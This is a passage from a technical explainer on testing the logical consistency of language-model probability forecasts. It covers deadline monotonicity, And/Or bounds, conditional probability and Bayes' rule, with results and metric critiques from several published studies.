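| At least 1 | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| At least 10 | 2% | 12% | 28% |

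The probabilities must not fall from left to right or rise from top to bottom. If one question has the easier threshold and the other has the later deadline, as with "at least 1 by 2030" and "at least 10 by 2035", either can have the higher probability, because neither implies the other.

The difference between the forecasts for two deadlines is the probability that the event happens between them. A forecaster who gives the first landing a 10% chance by 2030 and a 30% chance by 2035 is giving it a 20% chance of happening between those dates. Reversing the two numbers would make that chance −20%, which is impossible.

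The deadline rule applies only to outcomes that stay true once they happen. People being on Mars on December 31, 2030 doesn't guarantee that anyone will be there on December 31, 2035, because the first visitors may have gone home. The periods must also start at the same time. An earthquake in 2027 doesn't guarantee one in 2028, but it does count as one in "2027 or 2028". The usual mistake with thresholds is getting the direction wrong. Running 100 metres in under 9.50 seconds is harder than running it in under 9.55, so the smaller number needs the lower probability.

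Under the arbitrage metric, a reversal gets the same score as an equal disagreement between two wordings of one question. If a forecaster gives 70% to a landing by 2030 and 40% to one by 2035, a trader can sell the 2030 ticket and buy the 2035 ticket for a guaranteed profit of 9.5 cents, as with two wordings at 70% and 40%. Both trades win if the landing comes between the two dates. Otherwise the two questions resolve the same way, as two paraphrases would.

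### Combined events and the conjunction fallacy

The And and Or bounds also use implication. "P and Q" implies P, and P implies "P or Q", so the forecast for P should lie between the forecasts for those two. The upper limit for "P or Q" is the sum of the forecasts for P and Q, because that sum counts at least once every case in which either happens.

People often break the rule for "and". In the best-known example, which *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) reproduces, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in 1983 that people tend to think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although everyone who fits the first description also fits the second. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy.

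*Meaningless is better* (2024) lists three explanations. People may judge by how closely Linda matches their picture of a feminist or a bank teller. They may misunderstand "and", or they may average the probabilities of the two parts.

Averaging would leave a recognisable pattern in forecasts. If a forecaster gives P 10% and Q 60%, the average is 35%. That is too high for "P and Q", which can be at most 10%, and too low for "P or Q", which must be at least 60%. But a forecaster who gives 35% to both combinations passes the AndOr check exactly, because 35% + 35% = 10% + 60%, so a tester who ran only that check would miss both errors.

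#### Models that know the Linda problem

The Linda problem is a poor test for language models because so much has been written about it. *Analyzing Large language models chatbots* (2024) found that the chatbots of the time named the conjunction fallacy only in problems of the Linda type. They sometimes named it and still chose the wrong option, and sometimes chose the right one without mentioning it.

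*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gives a more extreme example, using Jev, the model that answers only in probabilities. The task was to choose whether it was more probable that a person has a certain occupation or that the person has it and also belongs to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses on the original version of the task, but wrongly in all 500 on an edited version with the same logic.

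Half of the responses listed the correct option first and half listed it second. On the original version, Jev's average probability for the correct option was 93.6% in one order and 86.5% in the other, but the order never changed its choice. On the edited version, that probability was below 3% in either order.

Random variation between repeated responses can't explain such a result. Memory of the famous version is a plausible explanation, though the test doesn't prove it. The 1,000 responses repeat only two versions of one problem, so they show that Jev can commit the fallacy, but not how often it would do so on other questions.

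The task also differs from a forecasting check because Jev saw both statements and had to compare them. A forecaster that answers each question separately can break the rule without preferring the longer description, for example by drawing on different evidence each time.

### How often o1-mini broke the bounds

Paleka and colleagues asked the questions separately. The table gives the share of checks that o1-mini failed under the arbitrage metric, with the average score in brackets. The Consequence check covers deadlines and thresholds.

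| Check | Forecasting websites | News |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 27% (0.03) | 18% (0.03) |
| And | 24% (0.02) | 23% (0.03) |
| Or | 48% (0.11) | 48% (0.05) |

o1-mini failed Negation on more than half of its pairs, but Consequence is a much easier check to pass. A forecaster that answered every question with a random number between 0% and 100% would get the order of a Consequence pair right half the time. Allowing for the small reversals that the pass mark forgives, it would fail only about four pairs in ten. The same forecaster would fail more than four negation pairs in five. Measured against random answers, o1-mini's 27% on Consequence is not clearly better than its 58% on Negation.

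The higher failure rate on Or needs a different explanation, because the And and Or bounds allow equally wide ranges for any pair of forecasts. If a forecaster gives P 20% and Q 30%, "P and Q" can be anywhere from 0% to 20%, and "P or Q" anywhere from 30% to 50%, so both ranges are 20 points wide.

The two ranges lie in different places. With forecasts of 20% and 30%, the range for "and" starts at 0%, so the forecaster can miss it only by answering too high. The range for "or" can be missed in both directions. The reverse is true for likely events. With forecasts of 70% and 80%, the range for "or" runs from 80% to 100%, so it can be missed only by answering too low, while the range for "and", from 50% to 70%, can be missed in both directions. If most of the events in the tests seemed unlikely to o1-mini, this would account for some of the difference. Another possible explanation is that the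 model has more trouble with "or". A tester could separate the two explanations by comparing the failure rates for likely and unlikely events.

The Or failures on the website questions were also large. If 48% of the checks fail and the average score over all checks is 0.11, the average failed check scores about 0.23. A forecaster would get that score by giving P 73% and "P or Q" only 27%. A few extreme answers could have raised the average, so a typical failure may be smaller.

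### Records and running totals over five dates

Fluri and colleagues asked for quantities instead of probabilities. They wrote 50 questions, some by hand and some with GPT-4's help, and posed each for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The questions covered sports records, the number of people who will have achieved some feat, and running totals such as new medicines approved by the US Food and Drug Administration.

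They measured violations with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if the forecasts are in the same order as the years and −1 if they are in the reverse order. The violation score, (1 − ρ)/2, runs from 0 for the right order to 1 for a complete reversal.

| Model | Temperature | Scores above 0.2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 42% | 0.23 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 26% | 0.14 |
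| GPT-4 | 0 | 16% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 12% | 0.11 |

For five forecasts with no ties, ranked from 1 to 5, the score is the sum of the squared differences between each forecast's rank and the rank it should have, divided by 40. If only the forecasts for two neighbouring years are in the wrong order, each is one rank out, and the score is (1 + 1)/40 = 0.05.

The score depends only on the order, so the size of the reversal makes no difference. Take two sets of forecasts for the number of people who will have climbed Everest:

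- 7,000, 8,000, 9,500, 9,400, 11,000
- 7,000, 8,000, 20,000, 8,100, 21,000

The forecast number of climbers falls by 100 between 2032 and 2036 in the first set and by 11,900 in the second, but both sets score 0.05. A forecast that the 100-metre record will slow by a hundredth of a second at each date, from 9.50 to 9.54 seconds, gets the worst possible score of 1.

A score above 0.2 therefore means that the order is badly wrong. If the forecast for 2025 is higher than those for 2028 and 2032, the score is only 0.15. If it is also higher than the one for 2036, the score rises to 0.3. Of the 120 possible orders, 99 score above 0.2, so a forecaster that ordered its answers at random would score above 0.2 on 82.5% of the questions. GPT-3.5-turbo at temperature 0 did so about half as often as the random forecaster would, and GPT-4 about a fifth as often.

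The score also penalizes some forecasts that obey the rule. Suppose a forecaster expects the sprint record to stay at 9.58 seconds through 2032 and to be 9.50 in 2036 and 2040. With the usual treatment of ties, ρ is 0.87 and the score is 0.067, which is worse than the score for the forecast in which the number of climbers falls by 11,900. Ties like these can't push a score above 0.2, so they affect the averages more than the percentages. If all five forecasts are the same, ρ is undefined.

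GPT-3.5-turbo did better at the higher temperature, perhaps because those forecasts were medians of six answers instead of three. The difference could also be due to chance, since it amounts to 21 questions against 13.

#### Ranges and repeat noise

Noise matters more here than for most checks, because a slow-moving quantity may change very little between two dates. To show its effect, Fluri and colleagues plotted GPT-4's six answers for each year on a few of the questions. On some questions, a line that never reverses direction can be drawn within the spread of answers, but on at least one, no such line is possible.

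They consider this a very weak standard, and say that a consistent model's whole prediction range should move in the right direction. In their example, a model predicts that the 100-metre record will be between 9.50 and 9.55 seconds by 2025 and between 9.45 and 9.58 by 2030. One can pick a falling pair of numbers from the two ranges, but the ranges still conflict. If the model gives a 95% chance that the record will be no slower than the top of each range, it gives a record of 9.55 or faster a 95% chance by 2025 but a smaller chance by 2030, which breaks the deadline rule.

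The example shows how the rule for quantities follows from the rule for deadlines. The chance that the count has reached any given number of climbers cannot fall over time. A tester could replace "How many people will have climbed Everest by 2036?" with "Will at least 9,000 people have climbed it by 2036?" and measure reversals with the arbitrage metric, which does account for their size.

### Which "best estimate" the question asks for

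The phrase "a single best numerical estimate" in the 2023 prompt could mean the average over the possible outcomes, the median or the most likely value. Only the average and the median have to follow the order of the years.

Suppose two similar drugs for a disease are in trials and will probably succeed or fail together. A forecaster considers how many the FDA will have approved by 2030 and by 2035.

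| | None | One | Two | Average | Median | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 1.1 | 1 | 2 |
| By 2035 | 5% | 50% | 45% | 1.4 | 1 | 1 |

These forecasts are coherent. The chance of at least one approval rises from 70% to 95%, and the chance of two rises from 40% to 45%. Yet the most likely number falls from two to one, because most of the cases with no approval by 2030 have one by 2035. A forecaster who reports the most likely number would answer "two" for 2030 and "one" for 2035, and so fail the test without making a mistake.

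The average can't fall, because the count for 2035 is at least as high as the count for 2030 however the trials turn out. The median can't fall either, because it is the largest number that the count has at least an even chance of reaching, and the chance of reaching any given number never decreases with time.

This probably explains few of the failures in 2023. The prompt's worked example estimated how many people will have climbed all 14 of the world's 8,000-metre mountains by 2030. It started from 44 climbers in 2021, added 2.5 a year for nine years and rounded the result to 67, which is close to an average. Most of the quantities also had many possible values and no reason for a second peak in their distributions. A bigger risk is that a model reports an average for one year and a median for the next. When a few outcomes are very large, the average can be well above the median, so mixing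 the two can make consistent forecasts appear to reverse. Asking for the median each time would prevent both problems.

The quantity must also be unable to reverse. Sports authorities sometimes annul a record after a doping case, and the official record then gets slower. A careful question writer would specify whether later corrections count.

### Near-perfect scores in Prophet Arena

More recent models have done far better on ordering. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from events on the prediction market Kalshi. Each event contains one or more yes-or-no questions, such as whether each team will win a championship. The analysis covers 72,136 questions from 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. About three quarters of the events were about sport.

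They calculated two consistency scores. The logical-chain score covers outcomes that imply one another, such as bitcoin being above $220,000 and above $200,000 at the end of 2026. It is the share of neighbouring pairs in a chain whose probabilities are in the right order, averaged over chains and then over events. The mutually exclusive score covers events in which exactly one of the outcomes must occur, and is the share of those events whose probabilities add up to 1. They allowed small deviations from 1 but did not state how small. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which events contained chains or exclusive outcomes.

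The table shows some of the 21 model versions they tested.

| Model | Logical chain | Mutually exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| GPT-5, medium | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 0.962 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | 0.930 | 0.994 |
| o3-mini | 0.930 | 0.994 |
| Grok-3-Mini | 0.901 | 0.994 |

Half of the versions scored 0.987 or more on logical chains, and Grok-3-Mini scored lowest. On exclusive outcomes, all 21 scored between 0.993 and 0.996. Yang and colleagues conclude that logical consistency is reliable and largely mature in most models.

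This conclusion is too strong, given the prompt. It listed all of an event's outcomes together and asked for every probability in one reply, so a model could see that $220,000 is above $200,000 and put its numbers in order. Answering related questions together can remove most of a model's incoherence, as the stock-return tests showed. The prompt also gave the latest market price of each outcome. Traders have a reason to keep those prices in order, so a model whose forecasts stayed close to the prices would share their consistency. The scores therefore don't conflict with o1-mini's failures on Consequence, which came from separate questions without market prices.

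The lower chain scores are also worse than they look, because they count pairs rather than whole chains. A chain of 20 price thresholds has 19 neighbouring pairs, so a model that gets 93% of them right averages more than one reversal per chain. However, even the smallest reversal lowers the score, though it would still meet the arbitrage pass mark.

Reasoning seems to help when a model sees the outcomes together. GPT-5's share of wrongly ordered pairs fell from 3.8% with minimal reasoning effort to 0.1% with high effort. The scores for exclusive outcomes show no such pattern and barely differ between the strongest and weakest models, so the few failures may come from the same events for every model, perhaps events that the judge had misclassified.

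### Forecasts that ignore the deadline

A model that gave 50% to every bitcoin price threshold would get a perfect logical-chain score on Prophet Arena, because equal answers never break a monotonicity rule. For the same reason, a forecaster can pass a deadline test by giving the same probability for 2030 and 2050.

Giving a later deadline the same probability as an earlier one is coherent but seldom believable. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives an event a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2030. If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance that it happens by the end of 2050 is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, because the period is six times as long. Answering 20% for 2050 as well implies that if the event hasn't happened by the end of 2030, it has no chance of happening in the next 20 years. This could be right for a vote on a bill that lapses in 2030, but it is implausible for a large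 earthquake.

Psychologists call it scope insensitivity when people's judgements hardly respond to the size or duration of what they are judging. A monotonicity check can't detect it, but a tester can add a question that turns the inequality into an equality, which makes the test a version of the But check. For example, the chance of a first Mars landing by 2030 plus the chance of a first landing from 2031 to 2050 must equal the chance of one by 2050. A forecaster who gives 20% for both deadlines and 30% for the period between them passes the monotonicity check but fails this one.

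When an event happens at a fairly steady, known rate, a tester can check the forecaster's probabilities against calculated values, instead of only checking that they don't fall as the deadline moves later. For example, if something has a 10% chance of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance of at least one occurrence is 10% over one year, 41% over five and 88% over twenty.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studied how a stated time horizon affects the choices of 30 models between short-term and long-term options. Claude models chose the long-term option 0–3% of the time for every horizon under ten years and 99% of the time at ten years. The study interprets this as the models applying a cutoff, with anything under ten years counting as short-term, rather than reasoning about what could be delivered in the time available.

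These were choices, for which a sharp switch can be sensible, and the study treats 0% as the right answer for one to five years and 100% from ten years on. A probability forecast should usually rise more gradually, but the result shows how a model could respond to a deadline without weighing its length. A forecaster that gave 20% for every deadline under ten years and 60% for every deadline of ten years or more would never give a later deadline a lower probability than an earlier one.

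### Later deadlines and later forecasts

Like the other consistency checks, these rules apply only to forecasts made with the same information, so they do not limit how much a forecast can change when news arrives. If a rocket explodes, a forecaster may cut the chance of a Mars landing by 2035 from 30% to 8%, even though it gave 10% to a landing by 2030 before the explosion. It breaks the deadline rule only if its new forecast for 2030 is above 8%.

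Extending a deadline raises the probability of an event, but that probability can fall as a fixed deadline gets closer and the event has not happened. If the event with a 20% chance of happening between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030 has not happened after two years, and the yearly risk is unchanged, the chance that it happens by the end of 2030 falls to about 11%.

Forecasts of quantities can fall in the same way. If Nepal and China closed Everest to climbers, a forecaster could reasonably lower its estimate of how many people will have reached the top by 2040 to below its earlier estimate for 2036. It would then have to lower its 2036 estimate too, though neither estimate could be lower than the number of people who had already reached the top.

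## Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

A conditional question asks about one event on the supposition that another happens, and is void if the other event doesn't happen. For example, a forecaster might give a mayor a 60% chance of re-election if unemployment in the city falls before the vote. The probability of B given A is the share of A's probability in which B also happens:

F(B given A) = F(A and B) / F(A)

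All the conditional checks follow from this definition.

### Four rules from one definition

Let A be the mayor's re-election and B a fall in unemployment. Multiplying both sides of the definition by F(A) gives the product rule, which is the Cond check:

F(A) × F(B given A) = F(A and B)

CondCond adds a third event. If A has a 40% chance, B has a 75% chance given A, and C has a 50% chance given both, then all three together must have a 15% chance.

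The chance of both A and B can also start from B. Since the two routes must give the same result, we get Bayes' rule:

F(A given B) × F(B) = F(B given A) × F(A)

Suppose the forecaster answers F(A) = 0.4, F(B) = 0.5, F(A given B) = 0.6 and F(B given A) = 0.5. Then F(A given B) × F(B) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, but F(B given A) × F(A) = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the answers imply two different probabilities that A and B both happen. If the other three answers are right, F(B given A) must be 0.30/0.4 = 0.75.

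We can see why by imagining 100 equally likely futures. Unemployment falls in 50 of them, and the mayor wins in 30 of those 50. The mayor wins in 40 futures in all, so unemployment falls in 30 of the 40 wins, or 75%.

The forecaster's probability of a win rises from 40% to 60% if unemployment falls, but its probability of falling unemployment stays at 50% given a win. These answers contradict each other, because if one event makes another more likely, the second must also make the first more likely. The check doesn't show which answer is wrong, since changing F(A) to 0.6 or F(A given B) to 0.4 would also restore Bayes' rule.

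The ExpEvidence check splits A into the cases where B happens and where it doesn't. In the 50 futures without a fall in unemployment, the mayor wins 10 times, or 20%. The mayor's overall chance of winning is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4. This average always lies between the two conditional forecasts, so a forecaster that answers 60% and 20% to the conditional questions cannot consistently give the mayor 70% overall, whatever probability it gives to a fall in unemployment.

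The four answers can satisfy Bayes' rule and still be incoherent. Suppose a forecaster gives A and B 90% each and both conditional questions 50%. The two products are equal, at 45%. But two events with a 90% chance each must happen together at least 80% of the time, so each conditional forecast should be at least about 89%. Bayes' rule doesn't detect this error because it only compares the two implied chances of "A and B", which are both 45%.

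### The arbitrage score when one bet may be void

For the Cond check, the forecaster quotes prices for A, for "B given A" and for "A and B". Paleka and colleagues list three possible outcomes. Both events happen, A happens without B, or A doesn't happen. In the last case the conditional question is void, so changing its price brings no profit or loss. The best guaranteed profit is:

V = −2 ln( √(F(A) × F(B given A) × F(A and B)) + √((1 − F(A) × F(B given A)) × (1 − F(A and B))) )

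This is the paraphrase formula applied to two prices for "A and B", one quoted directly and the other implied by the product. Suppose the forecaster gives A 40%, "B given A" 50%, and "A and B" 30%. The implied price is 20%, and V is 0.0135, just above the pass mark of 0.01. The trader raises the price of A to 43.5% and "B given A" to 56.7%, and lowers "A and B" to 24.7%. The table shows the profits in cents.

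| Outcome | A | B given A | A and B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | +8.38 | +12.57 | −19.60 | +1.35 |
| A happens without B | +8.38 | −14.38 | +7.35 | +1.35 |
| A does not happen | −6.00 | Void | +7.35 | +1.35 |

The frequentist metric divides the same ten-point gap by its expected scatter. With a for F(A), b for F(B given A) and c for F(A and B), the score is:

v = |ab − c| / √( ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c) + 0.001 )

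The score here is 0.18, about 3.6 standard deviations, which is also a failure. The frequentist metric is somewhat stricter on products than the arbitrage metric. A 20% chance calculated by multiplying two separately simulated answers varies less than one simulated directly for "A and B", so less of the gap counts as noise.

### The Bayes' rule test of 2023

Fluri and colleagues tested Bayes' rule on 51 sets of four questions about events that resolve between 2024 and 2050. They wrote some sets by hand and had GPT-4 write others from human-written examples. They avoided pairs of events that were independent or had an obvious causal link, so that it would sound natural to ask for the probability of either event given the other.

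In one set, A is the Republican Party winning the 2024 presidential election and B is the party winning the popular vote. A coherent forecaster might give P(A) = 50%, P(B) = 30%, P(B|A) = 57% and P(A|B) = 95%. P(A)P(B|A) and P(B)P(A|B) are then both 28.5%. A forecaster who confuses the two conditional questions and answers 95% to both gets products of 47.5% and 28.5%.

The violation score is the square root of the difference between the products.

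| Model | Temperature | Scores above 0.2 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0 | 68.6% | 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.5 | 64.7% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 58.8% | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 74.5% | 0.23 |

The square root makes these rates hard to compare with GPT-4's much lower 10.9% on negation. A score of 0.2 here corresponds to a gap of only 0.2² = 0.04, or four percentage points, in the probability that both events happen, while the negation test used the plain gap, so the same score meant 20 points. The mayor example, with products of 0.30 and 0.20, scores 0.32 and counts as a strong violation.

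Random variation alone can often produce a four-point gap. Suppose all four answers vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of five points. The difference between the products has a standard deviation of about five points, and it exceeds four points about 42% of the time. With the same noise, the sum of the two answers in a negation pair differs from 100% by more than 20 points only about 0.5% of the time.

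The metric is too lenient for rare events. If a forecaster gives A and B a 3% chance each, neither product can exceed 3%, so the score can't reach 0.2. The forecaster could answer 90% to one conditional question and 10% to the other without a strong violation, even though one implied chance of both events would be nine times the other.

Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 was clearly more consistent than GPT-3.5-turbo on every check except this one, and suggested that complex checks may keep exposing failures as models improve. The evidence for this suggestion is weak, because at temperature 0 the models' rates come from 35 and 30 sets out of 51, a difference too small to show an improvement or rule one out.

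### Failure rates on the later checks

Paleka and colleagues tested the product rule, the three-event chain and ExpEvidence, but not Bayes' rule in its four-question form. The table gives the share of failed checks under the arbitrage metric, with the average score in brackets.

| Forecaster | Questions | Cond | CondCond | ExpEvidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Forecasting websites | 41% (0.04) | 30% (0.03) | 47% (0.04) |
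| o1-mini | News | 66% (0.07) | 54% (0.04) | 45% (0.05) |
| GPT-4o-mini | News | 88% (0.062) | 85% (0.084) | 27% (0.015) |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | Resolving by 2028 | 66% (0.042) | 65% (0.044) | 35% (0.031) |

On the news questions, GPT-4o-mini failed Cond more often than o1-mini but had a slightly lower average score. Its contradictions were therefore smaller on average but appeared in nearly every tuple, which looks more like a systematic bias than occasional errors.

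GPT-4o-mini's results somewhat resemble those of a forecaster that always answers 50%. Such a forecaster fails every Cond check with a score of 0.069, but passes every ExpEvidence check, since 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. GPT-4o-mini's answers varied, but it may have had a milder form of the same fault, giving both events together a higher probability than its other two answers imply. The failure rates can't confirm this because they don't record the direction of the errors.

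A forecaster that ignores the condition can also pass ExpEvidence easily. If it gives the mayor 40% overall and 40% whether or not unemployment falls, the weighted average matches the overall forecast for any forecast about unemployment. Raising all three forecasts for the mayor by the same amount also doesn't cause a failure. GPT-4o-mini's low failure rate on this check is therefore weak evidence that its forecasts accounted for how the events were related.

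GPT-4o-mini failed only 20% of the And checks on the news questions, but the And check allows a range of answers, while Cond allows only one.

Failure rates on CondCond depend heavily on the metric. Under the frequentist threshold, o1-mini's failure rate on the news questions rises from 54% to 71%, and GPT-4o's on the 2028 questions rises from 65% to 89%. The frequentist metric allows for less noise in products, which would raise failure rates, and CondCond multiplies three answers instead of two.

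Cond and CondCond require writing conditional questions, but the effort is worthwhile partly because their scores correlated more strongly with forecasting accuracy than those of any other check in that study.

### Putting a supposition into words

Conditional questions are harder to write than negations or paraphrases, because the same sentence can ask for several different probabilities.

Forecasters can confuse supposing that something happens with causing it. The question "Given that the central bank cuts interest rates sharply next year, will there be a recession?" is about how often recessions accompany sharp cuts. The answer may be high, because central banks cut rates when the economy is weakening. A forecaster who instead considers what a cut would do to the economy may give a low answer, because cheaper borrowing helps prevent recessions.

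Suppose a sharp rate cut has a 25% chance, and a recession has a 60% chance given a cut, so the chance of both is 15%. A forecaster might answer the joint question with 15% but read the conditional question as a causal one and answer 20%. Its answers then imply a joint chance of only 5% (25% × 20%), so it fails the Cond check with a score of 0.03, although both answers may be sensible for the questions as it understood them. "Given that" or "conditional on" is safer wording than "if the bank were to cut rates", which is more likely to be read causally.

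The order of events can also mislead a forecaster. In the mayor example, unemployment falls before the vote, but a forecaster asked "Given that the mayor wins, will unemployment fall?" may think about the mayor's next term. "Given that the mayor wins, will unemployment have fallen before the vote?" avoids this. Any Bayes' rule test on events that happen at different times needs at least one question that conditions on the later event. The example of the election and the popular vote avoids most of the problem because the same votes decide both.

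A condition can resolve after the outcome. Paleka and colleagues wanted to filter out unnatural questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion by 2030 given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows 40% by 2040. This probability is well defined as the share of futures with that much growth in rice production in which SpaceX reaches the valuation. But nobody would know in 2030 whether the condition held, and forecasters have little practice with such questions.

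Very unlikely conditions cause a different problem, because the forecaster must first work out how the condition might have come about. If a small party wins a national election, for example, there was probably a scandal or a crisis that also affects other events. The Cond check cannot show whether the forecaster did this well. If the forecaster gives the condition a 2% chance and both events together a 1% chance, the conditional forecast should be 50%, but any answer from 1% to 100% passes under the arbitrage metric.

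The resolution criteria must also say what happens if the condition fails. If the question resolves "no" instead of becoming void, the right answer is the chance of both events, not the conditional probability. If A has a 40% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, a careful reader would answer 20% to the conditional question. The check would multiply 40% by 20% and compare the result, 8%, with the correct joint chance of 20%, so the reader would fail with a score of 0.03.

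This mistake is easy to make when combining two sets of criteria. The question about Russian astronauts in the previous examples resolves no if no mission takes place. If a writer copies that rule into "Given that Russian astronauts land on the Moon, will SpaceX land people on Mars?", the conditional question will resolve no when there is no mission, although it should be void.

For ExpEvidence, the two conditions must also be exact opposites. For example, the question about the space industry's revenue if the Democrats win the House of Representatives is paired with one about its revenue if they fail to gain a majority. If the second condition were a Republican majority instead, the weights would not cover an even split between the parties.

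### Conditional probabilities inside a model

Researchers can avoid the ambiguities of a written answer by estimating the probability from the model's internal state. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, did this for 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal state as it processes a statement and estimate the probability that the statement is true, false or neither.

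For conditional probabilities, Dies and colleagues gave the models statements of the form "Given x, P" about city locations, medical treatments and word definitions. A conditional whose condition is false counts as neither true nor false, much as a conditional forecasting question becomes void. In the mayor example, where A has a 40% chance and B has a 50% chance given A, the statement "Given A, B" has a 20% chance of being true, a 20% chance of being false and a 60% chance of being neither. Dividing the 20% for true by the 40% for true or false gives the ordinary conditional probability of 50%. Dies and colleagues deliberately left out this division in their main measure, so their estimates are not directly comparable with the forecasts in a Cond check.

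They measured incoherence by how much the probabilities for two statements and the conditional would have to change to fit a single distribution. Exact coherence was uncommon, but the median change was small, between 0.015 and 0.062 depending on the subject. The statements were factual claims rather than forecasts. The probes were also trained on conditionals whose labels follow the rules of logic, so some of the coherence may come from that training rather than from the models.

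### From supposing to learning

The checks so far compare answers based on the same information, whereas updating means answering again after learning something new. If a forecaster gives the mayor a 60% chance if unemployment falls, it should also give 60% after learning that unemployment has fallen, provided it learns nothing else relevant.

Coherence at each moment does not guarantee sensible updating, because a forecaster could give coherent answers today and an unrelated coherent set tomorrow. Paleka and colleagues left out a separate check for updating because they considered conditional probabilities already covered by Cond, CondCond and ExpEvidence. But those checks only test the forecaster's answers under a supposition, and a model may respond differently when its prompt presents the same fact as news.

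A forecaster whose updates don't match its conditional forecasts can also lose money for certain. Suppose a trader knows that if unemployment falls, the forecaster will give the mayor 50% instead of the 60% it gives now on that supposition. The trader makes two bets today and, if unemployment falls, one more later:

- Sell the forecaster a ticket for $0.60 that pays $1 if the mayor wins, with a refund if unemployment does not fall.
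- Buy a ticket for $0.05 that pays $0.10 if unemployment does not fall.
- If unemployment falls, buy a ticket on the mayor from the forecaster for $0.50.

If unemployment falls, the two tickets on the mayor cancel out and leave the trader 10 cents, minus the 5 cents paid for the other ticket. If it doesn't, the trader refunds the $0.60 and collects 10 cents on a ticket that cost 5. The profit is 5 cents either way. The trader must know the forecaster's update in advance, which is difficult with a person but easier with a language model, because a tester can put each possible piece of news into a prompt and record the resulting forecast.

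A tester can check for this mismatch by asking a conditional question in one session and supplying the condition as established fact in another. The added text should contain nothing else relevant to the question. A real news article about falling unemployment, for example, might also mention the mayor's popularity, which would make a different answer reasonable.

### Do language models update in the right direction?

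*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models update their beliefs according to the odds form of Bayes' rule. Under this rule, evidence should multiply the odds between two possibilities by the ratio of how likely the evidence is under each. If a remark is three times as likely from someone whose favourite author is Jane Austen as from someone who prefers Shakespeare, hearing it should triple the odds of Austen over Shakespeare.

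In one of their examples, a conversation about literature leads to "My favourite author is", and the researchers measure the probability that the model assigns to each name. They then insert the evidence "I prefer reading social observers" before that sentence and measure the probabilities again. Separately, they put each author's name first and measure how probable the model finds the evidence afterwards. This gives two numbers for each case:

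- **Expected update:** the logarithm of the evidence's probability after one name divided by its probability after the other.
- **Observed update:** the change in the log-odds between the two names when the model sees the evidence.

A model that follows Bayes' rule exactly gives the same number for both. The main measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, is the correlation between the two over 6,460 cases. GPT-4o generated the material, which covers ten categories, each with at least five possibilities, 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories.

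The table shows some of the results. The slope is the average size of the observed update relative to the expected one, and the last column is the share of cases in which the two updates were in the same direction.

| Model family | Parameters | Correlation | Slope | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 billion | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 billion | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
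| Llama 3 | 1.24 billion | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 billion | 0.667 | 0.390 | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 billion | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Larger models did better, with a correlation of 0.906 between a model's coefficient and the logarithm of its parameter count. But every model updated too little. With a slope of 0.482, evidence that should triple the odds multiplies them by only about 1.7, so a model that starts at even odds moves to 63% instead of 75%. Even the largest Qwen model moved in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time.

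The coefficient is a correlation, so it does not measure this shortfall. A model that always updated half as far as it should would get a perfect score, so the slope is also needed. Imran and colleagues do not know why the slopes are low, but they found lower slopes for less probable evidence and suspect this is part of the reason. Noise in the expected updates would also lower the slope, even if the model's updates were the right size on average.

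These results differ from those of 2023, when GPT-4 showed no clear gain over GPT-3.5-turbo on Bayes' rule. One proposed explanation was the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Imran and colleagues reply that this should have affected their models too. They suspect the cause was the 2023 metric, which measures the size of the error and so may penalize more confident forecasts. A simpler possible explanation is the small number of question sets in 2023.

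The 2025 models were all base models, without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters. The experiment also measured the probabilities they assigned to the next words in a conversation, rather than forecasts they stated. It therefore doesn't show whether the trend continues in current assistants.

#### Opponents and users as evidence

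*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the same correlation to games in which a model must work out its opponent's strategy. If one type of opponent makes a certain move 90% of the time and another makes it 30% of the time, seeing that move should triple the odds of the first type. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did, but updating deteriorated as the games progressed.

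Here the expected updates come from the strategies' actual probabilities, whereas Imran and colleagues used each model's own probabilities. A model can therefore score low in the games because it misjudges how an opponent behaves, even if it updates correctly given its own beliefs.

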